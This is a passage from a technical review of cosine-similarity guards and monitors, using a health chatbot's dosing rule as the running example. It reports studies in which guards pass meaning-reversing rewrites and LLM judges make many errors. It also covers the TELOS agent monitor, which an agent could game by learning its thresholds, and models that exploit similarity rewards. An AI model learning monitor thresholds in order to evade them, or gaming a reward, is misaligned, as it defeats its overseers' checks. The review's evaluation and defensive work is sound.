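The agreeing text scores higher in both columns, but no threshold can pass the restatement, which scores 0.65, while flagging the reversal, which scores 0.90. A threshold of 0.62 passes both, and a threshold of 0.92 flags both. The best possible balanced accuracy is 0.75. The restatement and the reversal are the most common cases in natural writing.

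Frias found that the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, with a median difference of 0.264. Frias then tested every configuration and task with five thresholds taken from real software or a vendor's advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95). Across the 90 combinations, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and its median was 0.525.

### A guard that approved everything

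The production system in the audit compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of the original, and it flagged none of them. One rewrite replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants who report chest tightness, and it scored 0.9608.

The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it never flagged any text. All 56 harmful changes scored at least 0.832, far above the threshold. Moving the threshold would have helped very little, because balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58, even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data.

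The table gives the AUROC for four types of change in the two sets of texts that Frias used. An AUROC below 0.5 means the harmful changes tended to score higher than the faithful rewrites.

| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

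These texts were not matched for overlap, so the figures include the confounder's effect. Changing "must" to "should" replaces one word, and almost any faithful rewrite changes more than that. The results describe how the guard would treat ordinary edits, but they don't prove that its encoder lacks information about obligations.

The toolkit components did poorly too. On Frias's test pairs, the answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and the redundancy filter discarded 20% to 90% of the documents that disagreed with the one it kept. Frias read the test suites of four components and found no case in which two texts shared their wording but differed in the decision, so the developers could have run every test without seeing the problem.

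### Three repairs that did not hold up

Frias tested three obvious fixes on the guard's original test set and on a second, separately written set. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, which had done best in the audit. The second used logistic regression to combine the cosine with the Jaccard index, so that the cut-off could vary with the overlap. The third replaced cosine with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Chance performance is 0.5 in every cell.

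| Repair | Original set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Correction for overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had set a pass mark of 0.70 for the overlap correction on the second set and predicted that it would meet it. The correction failed because the link between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index of 0.11 to 0.50 with the instruction in the original set, and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A team that tested only on its own examples would have seen a score of 0.750 and released a check that does little better than chance.

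However, the evidence against the repairs is weak. The original set had only five faithful rewrites and the second had only ten, so a few different scores could have changed the results a lot. The 95% interval for the entailment model on the second set runs from 0.36 to 0.71.

The audit as a whole has similar limits. Each cell of the four-way design has ten pairs per task, and most of the intervals for individual encoders include chance. One language model generated the pairs in the style of one project, a single annotator labelled them, and Frias tested only one deployed system end to end. The "separate author" of the second set was an isolated session with a model, not another person.

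Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, ran a larger test with matched overlap on 900 English sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, but in some pairs a change in word order changes the meaning. Most of the 19 encoders had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. These scores are well below Frias's best results, possibly because a change in word order is harder for encoders to detect than a direct reversal. On pairs of Quora questions, also matched for overlap, three of the encoders scored 0.81 to 0.83. An encoder's AUROC on one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

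Deng also trained those three encoders on the word-order pairs. Their AUROC rose to 0.87–0.93 on new pairs of that type but fell to 0.69–0.74 on the Quora questions. Like the overlap correction, this fix worked only on the type of text used to fit it.

### When a score counts as a measurement

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) see the same mistake across research that uses text to study society. Researchers take a convenient geometric quantity, usually a cosine, and name it after what they want to measure, such as novelty or bias, without enough evidence that the two correspond.

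Like Blair and colleagues, they split an embedding into two parts at right angles: $c$, which reflects the property of interest, and $z$, which reflects everything else, such as topic, style and length. The cosine is the sum of both parts' contributions.

Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and $c$ accounts for 0.04 of the squared length. Two texts with identical $z$ and exactly opposite $c$ have a cosine of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, while two texts with identical $c$ whose $z$ parts have a dot product of 0.5 have a cosine of 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54.

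Li and colleagues also argue that training without labels cannot identify which direction represents $c$, because a rotated version of the space would explain the data equally well. This is a problem for interpreting a single axis, but it isn't a strong objection to cosine, because rotating the space doesn't change it. The more serious problem is that the score mixes $c$ and $z$.

Their remedy is to collect several kinds of evidence, two of which matter most here. Discriminant validity means that the score is distinct from nuisance factors such as topic and length. Incremental validity means that the score predicts human labels better than those factors do alone.

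They demonstrate both with a score for gratitude in Reddit comments, calculated from sentence embeddings. Eight variants of the score had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97. But the topic of a comment explained 78% of the variation in the score, and a model that used only topic, length and style reached an AUROC of 0.966. Adding the score raised this to 0.983, so the embeddings did contribute something, but much less than one would infer from the score's AUROC alone.

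Evidence of this kind is rare. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts. Eleven fully reported whether the measure or its labels were reliable, but none fully showed that the measure was distinct from nuisance factors. A cosine score is perfectly repeatable, but it can still measure the wrong thing.

The health service can run the same analysis by asking pharmacists to label a sample of replies, then testing how well length, topic and word overlap with the policy predict the cosine. If adding the cosine to those three features doesn't help predict the pharmacists' labels, the check is measuring simpler features of the replies rather than compliance.

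### Testing a check before relying on it

A sound test starts with a written definition of a violation and a pass mark, both fixed before anyone sees a score. Chen and Le (2026) did this in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* for gates, which are AI systems that decide whether to delete a stored fact about a user. A gate could delete facts on its own only if it did so in at most 5% of cases where nothing had changed and at most 20% of cases where a remark hinted at a change. Their separate label for hints is worth copying for borderline outputs such as "Most adults take one or two," which is neither clearly individual dosing advice nor clearly acceptable. Forcing such outputs into either group would distort both error rates.

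The next step is to measure a baseline on the chatbot's replies about unrelated topics, and then to add acceptable replies that are harder to distinguish from violations. Chen and Le found that most of their first unchanged cases were off-topic, so they added remarks from the same conversation as the stored fact. A gate with a cosine threshold of 0.5 wrongly fired on 21.3% of these remarks. For the dosing rule, hard cases would include replies that explain what a medicine does, or that mention tablets but decline to say how many to take.

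Artificial violations can be too easy to detect as well. Sinha made one set of false answers by swapping answers between questions, and the combined score detected 95.8% of them with no false alarms. With the same target on three sets of real model errors, the false-alarm rates were 50%, 88% and 100%.

Next, the service should test matched reversal pairs. It should write all four versions of each test text, include changes in obligation and quantity as well as negation, and calculate the AUROC separately for high and low overlap. If the service is checking replies, the pairs should be replies, such as "You should take two tablets" and "You should not take two tablets", alongside versions that keep each decision but change the wording. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 at both levels of overlap, the service should change the encoder or the policy vector before it works on the threshold.

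Some of the test cases should come from people who did not build the check. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) offer a partial substitute in *ALEE*, which takes *Sentence Smith*, the program that alters the meaning of existing English sentences, and extends it to whole paragraphs. When they inspected 200 pairs from each of three collections, at least 99% were valid. Their tests compared the English versions with a translation. Encoders detected negation more reliably than swapped roles, antonyms or more general words, and accuracy was about 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences. A test set of mainly short negations would therefore overstate an encoder's accuracy. The program works on general text, so the service would still need pharmacists or patients to write examples about doses.

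The service should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure the error rates on another, with an uncertainty interval for each. A common choice is the Wilson interval. If a check flags a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If the check wrongly flags 10 of 200 acceptable replies, the estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. If 1% of all replies violate the policy and the check catches 90% of them, the share of flags that are correct could be from about 9% to 25%. Testing 2,000 acceptable replies would narrow the confidence interval to between 4.1% and 6.0% if the observed rate stayed at 5%.

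The interval can also change whether a system passes. One of Chen and Le's gates deleted 15.5% of the facts whose change was only implied, which is within their 20% limit, but the interval's upper end was 24.0%, above the limit. The formula assumes that cases are independent, and four versions of the same sentence are not. For matched pairs, the developer should instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of versions.

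Once the check is running, a person should also read a random sample of the replies that pass. Reviewing only the flagged replies shows how many flags are wrong, but not what the check misses or how common violations are.

The service should repeat the tests whenever the encoder, the policy, the chatbot or its users change. A new encoder alone can require a very different threshold. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) had to raise its threshold from 0.55 to 0.85 when it switched from MiniLM to gte-base.

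Performance can change even if the software stays the same. In several years of customer-support messages, Xin and Abouelseoud found that the share of reusable answers drifted so much that a model trained on earlier labels made the cache worse. A simple statistical test for a sudden shift in the labels detected the problem. The health service could run a similar test on the replies that its reviewers label each month.

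## How cosine compares with entailment models, trained guards and language-model judges

A cosine check turns the policy and the reply into separate vectors before comparing them. Other checks process the two texts together or are trained on labelled violations. Most of them need more compute, and they also make errors.

### How each check reads the policy

An encoder embeds the rule and the reply separately, so it can't adapt either vector to the comparison.

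A cross-encoder reads both texts together, so its vector for each word can also draw on the words in the other text. The "not" in a rule can therefore change how the network processes "take two tablets" in a reply. But the network still has to learn to use the "not". In the earlier test with supporting and opposing arguments, re-sorting the results with a cross-encoder barely reduced the number of arguments from the wrong side.

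A cross-encoder reads the two texts together, so the developer also can't store a vector for each text and reuse it. Checking 10,000 replies against 50 rules takes 10,050 passes through an encoder, one for each text, but 500,000 passes through a cross-encoder, one for each pair.

An entailment model is usually a cross-encoder trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike cosine, entailment depends on the order of the two texts. "Take two tablets tonight" entails "the reply states a dose", but the reverse doesn't hold. To use an entailment model, the health service would have to rewrite its rule "do not give individual dosing advice" as a statement such as "the reply states a dose", because a command can't follow from another text.

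Trained guards are classifiers that learn from labelled violations. The simplest work much like the cosine check. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) embeds a user's prompt and passes the vector to a small classifier. One version uses logistic regression, which takes the dot product of the embedding and a list of weights, so the weights are in effect a policy vector learned from labelled examples. Many guards detect only the categories in their training data. *LPG* (2026) describes newer "policy-aware" guards, which take a written policy as input each time they run, so they need no retraining when the policy changes.

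A language-model judge is a general model that receives the policy and the reply and gives a verdict. *BMMS* (2026) uses its judge to check one rule at a time. Testing 4 models on 50 rules with 10 prompts per rule would take 2,000 calls to the judge, and these calls make up most of the cost.

Cosine is not always faster than these alternatives. *Reflex-Guard* takes a median of 41 milliseconds with logistic regression, and most of that time goes to computing the embedding. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) puts the policy in a language model's prompt and has the model output a single token, "allow" or "block", which takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Written reasoning makes a guard slow. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 4 billion parameters that reasons only on some cases, has a latency of 7.45 seconds. It reached an F1 of 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, compared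 with 88.8 for a model more than six times its size.

### Comparisons on the same data

In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) tested several methods on a police department's written policies. Their system looks for rules that conflict, such as one that requires two hours of refresher training a year and another that requires four. The test set has 302 pairs of passages, 26 of which conflict.

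| Method | Task | Conflicts found |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Rank the conflicting passage in the top 10 of 19,737 | 57% |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | Label a given pair | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Label a given pair | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Label a given pair | 88% |

Cosine had the harder task of finding the passage among thousands, so the table doesn't show that it is worse at judging a pair. A fairer comparison is with cosine's own result on redundant pairs, in which both passages say the same thing. It found 85% of those in the same kind of search, although more than half of the redundant pairs in the test set were identical word for word.

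Cosine missed conflicts between passages that share little wording. One rule bars narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty, and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither was among the other's 20 nearest passages. The test probably overstates cosine's performance, because Baker and colleagues chose pairs that had some terms in common. The results are also imprecise, because the search test had only 14 usable conflicts. A language model assigned the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones.

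In *POLIS-Bench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on questions about government policies. They measured each answer's cosine similarity to a reference answer and asked a language model whether the answer was correct. Across the models, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was about −0.15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity, 0.71, but the lowest accuracy, 40%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, 77%, with a similarity of 0.65. Yang and colleagues suggest that some models copied policy clauses without answering the question.

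After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on similar questions, its accuracy rose from 53% to about 96%, but its similarity rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

The study's similarity measure puts cosine at a disadvantage because it averages over every pairing of a sentence in the answer with a sentence in the reference. If a reference has two sentences with a cosine of 0.4 to each other, an exact copy would score only (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.70. The judge's verdicts may also contain errors, so the study is stronger evidence that the two measures disagree than it is of which one is right.

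Opposite answers can also score low. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares how people and models answer questions about driving, replaced embedding similarity with a language-model judge. Answers that contradicted each other and answers about different things both had low cosines, so the score couldn't distinguish disagreement from a change of subject. The contradictory answers probably scored low because they were written independently, and so shared fewer words than a sentence and a copy edited to reverse its meaning.

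### Using cosine to check a judge

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues used embedding similarity to test whether a judge's scores were trustworthy. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore good behaviour by changing its activations one layer at a time. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, rated the replies for honesty or compassion from 0 to 100.

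Herbster and colleagues then compared the same replies with those the model gave under a well-behaved prompt. For compassion, they took the cosine between whole replies. For honesty, because a single sentence can be a lie, they matched each sentence in each reply with its nearest counterpart in the other and combined the cosines from both directions.

Cosine similarity and the judge agreed on which layers worked best. For honesty, similarity peaked at layers 23 to 26, and the judge's best layer was 26. For compassion, both peaked at about layer 29. The results for a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, also agreed.

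This is good evidence that the judge was responding to a real change in the replies. But the conditions suited cosine unusually well, because the reference was a good answer to the same question from the same model, and the scores were averages over 40 or 112 test prompts. A policy check has to be right about individual replies, whereas an average can identify the best layer even if the cosine is wrong about many of them.

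### How often judges are wrong

Some language-model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a language-model judge decided whether replies showed particular violations. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement among the annotators.

The judge in *PROBE* (2026), which audits AI agents that use software tools, did much worse. It flagged 77% of cases as violations, while two human annotators flagged 20%. Based on the counts, it caught 38 of 42 violations but also flagged 121 of 165 acceptable cases, so only 24% of its flags were correct. The annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, so vague rules don't explain the errors.

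Judges can also miss most violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, found only one of the five violations that people identified in 30 runs of an agent. The committee still agreed with people on 24 of 30 runs, because most runs contained no violation.

Accuracy also varies between types of reply. The judge in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) matched a human rater on 35 of 38 replies labelled "compliance" and 18 of 21 refusals, but on only 5 of 27 labelled "safe help". The health service would need to test accuracy on "safe help" replies carefully, because its chatbot should often explain a medicine while declining to give a dose.

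A judge's errors depend on both the model and the prompt. When Baker and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.8 as the model that makes the final decision in one of their designs, the share of conflicts labelled correctly fell from 88% to 42%. They had written the prompt for Sonnet, which may explain part of the drop. When they rewrote another prompt for Llama, the share it labelled correctly rose from 65% to 81%.

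A judge may also favour text from its own model. *BMMS* avoids this by never using a model under test as a judge. It also keeps the judge's version and sampling settings constant, because verdicts can otherwise change between runs.

### Letting cosine choose what the judge reads

A developer can save money by using cosine to select replies for a judge. In the earlier example, the cosine check flagged 585 of 10,000 replies, of which 90 were violations. Suppose a judge reads those 585, catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable replies. If the two checks make independent errors, the final list has 81 violations and about 50 false alarms. About 62% of the flags are right, up from 15%, and the judge has read only 6% of the replies. Missed violations rise from 10 to 19.

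The result depends heavily on the judge. With the error rates from *PROBE*, the final list would have about 81 violations and 363 false alarms, so only 18% of the flags would be right.

Many combined systems send only uncertain cases to the slower check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives a simple rule for a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, where $\delta$ sets the width of the uncertain range:

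- block the text if $s > 0.5 + \delta$
- allow it if $s < 0.5 - \delta$
- otherwise pass it to a larger model.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter encoder with an 8-billion-parameter guard. F1 on responses rose from 65.0 to 70.2 when the share of responses sent to the larger model rose from 35% to 58%.

This kind of routing works when the fast check makes most of its mistakes near the threshold, but cosine can also be wrong far from it. The rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, so a system that escalated only borderline scores would have passed it. The health service would do better to use cosine only to detect the subject. It could send every reply that resembles dosing advice, including refusals, to the judge, which would check whether the reply gives a dose.

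Even then, the judge can't correct a violation that cosine never selects. One of the designs in *Policy Central* retrieves each passage's nearest neighbours by cosine and gives the pairs to a judge. Cosine finds 57.1% of the conflicts and the judge labels 73.1% correctly, so the estimated share found overall is

$$0.571 \times 0.731 = 0.418.$$

A perfect judge would raise this only to 57.1%. Baker and colleagues also replaced cosine with keyword search, which made almost no difference to overall recall.

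Their other design uses two language models instead of cosine. A small one screens every passage, and a stronger one checks the passages it flags. This design found 61.5% of the conflicts, but screening a single document against the library would cost an estimated $40 to $80 and take about an hour. The cosine design checked the whole library in five minutes for $13.

### TELOS

TELOS, a commercial monitor for AI agents, puts each action through four fast checks and uses no language model. The operator declares an agent's purpose, such as reviewing code and running tests, and sets boundaries, such as never releasing software without approval. The system turns the declaration into a central vector.

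1. A search for 9,458 forbidden patterns stops the action if it finds a match.
2. A small trained classifier looks for boundary violations.
3. An encoder measures how close the action is to each part of the declared purpose.
4. A contrast score compares the action with the purpose vector, relative to a baseline of safe actions.

An action with a "fidelity" of at least 0.45 goes ahead. Between 0.35 and 0.45, it goes ahead but the system flags it for review, and below 0.35 it stops and waits for a person. The company reports a median time of about 15 milliseconds for all four layers.

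The performance figures also come from the company. According to TELOS's *Evidence, not marketing*, the classifier caught 91.8% of violations and wrongly flagged 5.2% of acceptable actions in a test of 171 examples. In 31 days of use, the system scored more than 29,520 actions by one agent and stopped 11% of them, or about 105 a day. These figures don't show how many stops were justified. None of 2,550 attack scenarios succeeded, but the company notes that those tests cover harmful content, not attempts to evade the monitor.

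TELOS lists several other limits. The false-alarm rate reaches 24.8% in generic contexts. At that rate, if 1% of actions were violations, fewer than 4% of flags would be correct. Accuracy on ambiguous actions is 69.7%, which the company considers too low for safety-critical use without human oversight. All the evidence from live use comes from one agent and one operator, and the encoder was trained on English text.

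The design also lacks a layer that processes a boundary and an action together, as a cross-encoder does. The system cannot distinguish an approved command to release software from an unapproved one unless the approval appears in the text it scores.

The company also acknowledges that an agent could learn the thresholds by observing which actions pass. It calls this a Goodhart vulnerability, after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

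### Selecting or training for a high score

Developers create the same problem deliberately when they use cosine to choose among replies or to train a model, as SecureCAI does with its adherence score. Suppose that a reply's score is $t + c$, where $t$ comes from its topic and wording and $c$ from whether it complies. Let both be normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_c$ and a correlation of $\rho$. If selection raises the average score by $\Delta$, the compliance part changes on average by

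$$\Delta\,\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_t}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_t^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_t}.$$

With $\sigma_t = 0.08$, $\sigma_c = 0.02$ and $\Delta = 0.10$, the compliance part rises by only 0.006 if topic and compliance are unrelated, and the other 0.094 comes from topic and wording. If their correlation is −0.5, the compliance part falls by 0.008. A negative correlation is plausible for the dosing rule because replies that violate it still stay on its subject, so selecting the highest-scoring replies could produce more violations.

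In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write artificial medical abstracts that resembled a private collection. The reward was the average embedding similarity between each generated abstract and the private ones, but the reward was zero unless the abstract passed a length check and GPT-4o judged that it followed its prompt.

When Xu and colleagues removed this condition, the average similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56, above the 0.54 that real abstracts scored. But the texts became less useful for training a small GPT-2 model, which correctly predicted 36.9% of the tokens in real abstracts, down from 38.3%. The similarity reward alone still helped, since texts from the untrained Qwen model gave only 33.0%. Penalizing the model more for moving away from its original behaviour didn't solve the problem in early tests.

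Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, rewarded a model for writing Tibetan text close in meaning to a reference. Their encoder handles several languages, so a reply that mixed Tibetan and Chinese could still score well. They therefore added a reward for using one language. Language-model judges preferred the model's headlines to those of a model trained on examples in the ordinary way, with a win rate 16.1% higher. In the translation experiment, the rewarded model also kept more of its ability in Chinese, scoring 5.15 points higher on a reading test.

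Zhang and colleagues call the language reward a hard constraint, but they add it to the similarity reward, with weights of 1.0 for language and 1.5 for similarity. A mixed-language reply with a perfect similarity reward therefore scores 1.5, while a single-language reply with a similarity reward of 0.3 scores 1.45. The condition in *DP-RFT* is stricter because high similarity can't make up for failing it.

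A cosine reward can outperform a language-model judge's reward when the reference is a good answer. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. They rewarded cosine similarity to a tutor's explanation, minus similarity to the average explanation, and gave separate rewards for the correct answer and the right format. Ratings based on comparisons by three language models imply that its explanations would beat those from a model trained with a judge's reward about 60% of the time. The two models' accuracy was almost identical, at 58.1% and 58.0%. Pappone and colleagues warn that a model could still exploit the cosine reward.

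Labelled preferences, when available, usually give a better reward than cosine similarity. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a trained reward model predicted preferences significantly better than similarity to a reference answer did, even with OpenAI's strongest encoder. A cross-encoder, which reads the two texts together, still needs safeguards. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses one to reward the steps of a failed attempt that resemble those of a successful one. It credits each step of the successful attempt only once, so that an agent can't keep collecting rewards by repeating routine steps.

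In most of these experiments, the reference was an example of what the model should produce. The dosing rule is not an example of a good reply, so a chatbot trained to score well against it might learn to recite the rule or talk about doses. If the health service wanted to use cosine in training, it should compare replies with a pharmacist's answers to the same questions and give no reward to any reply that fails a separate check against the rule.
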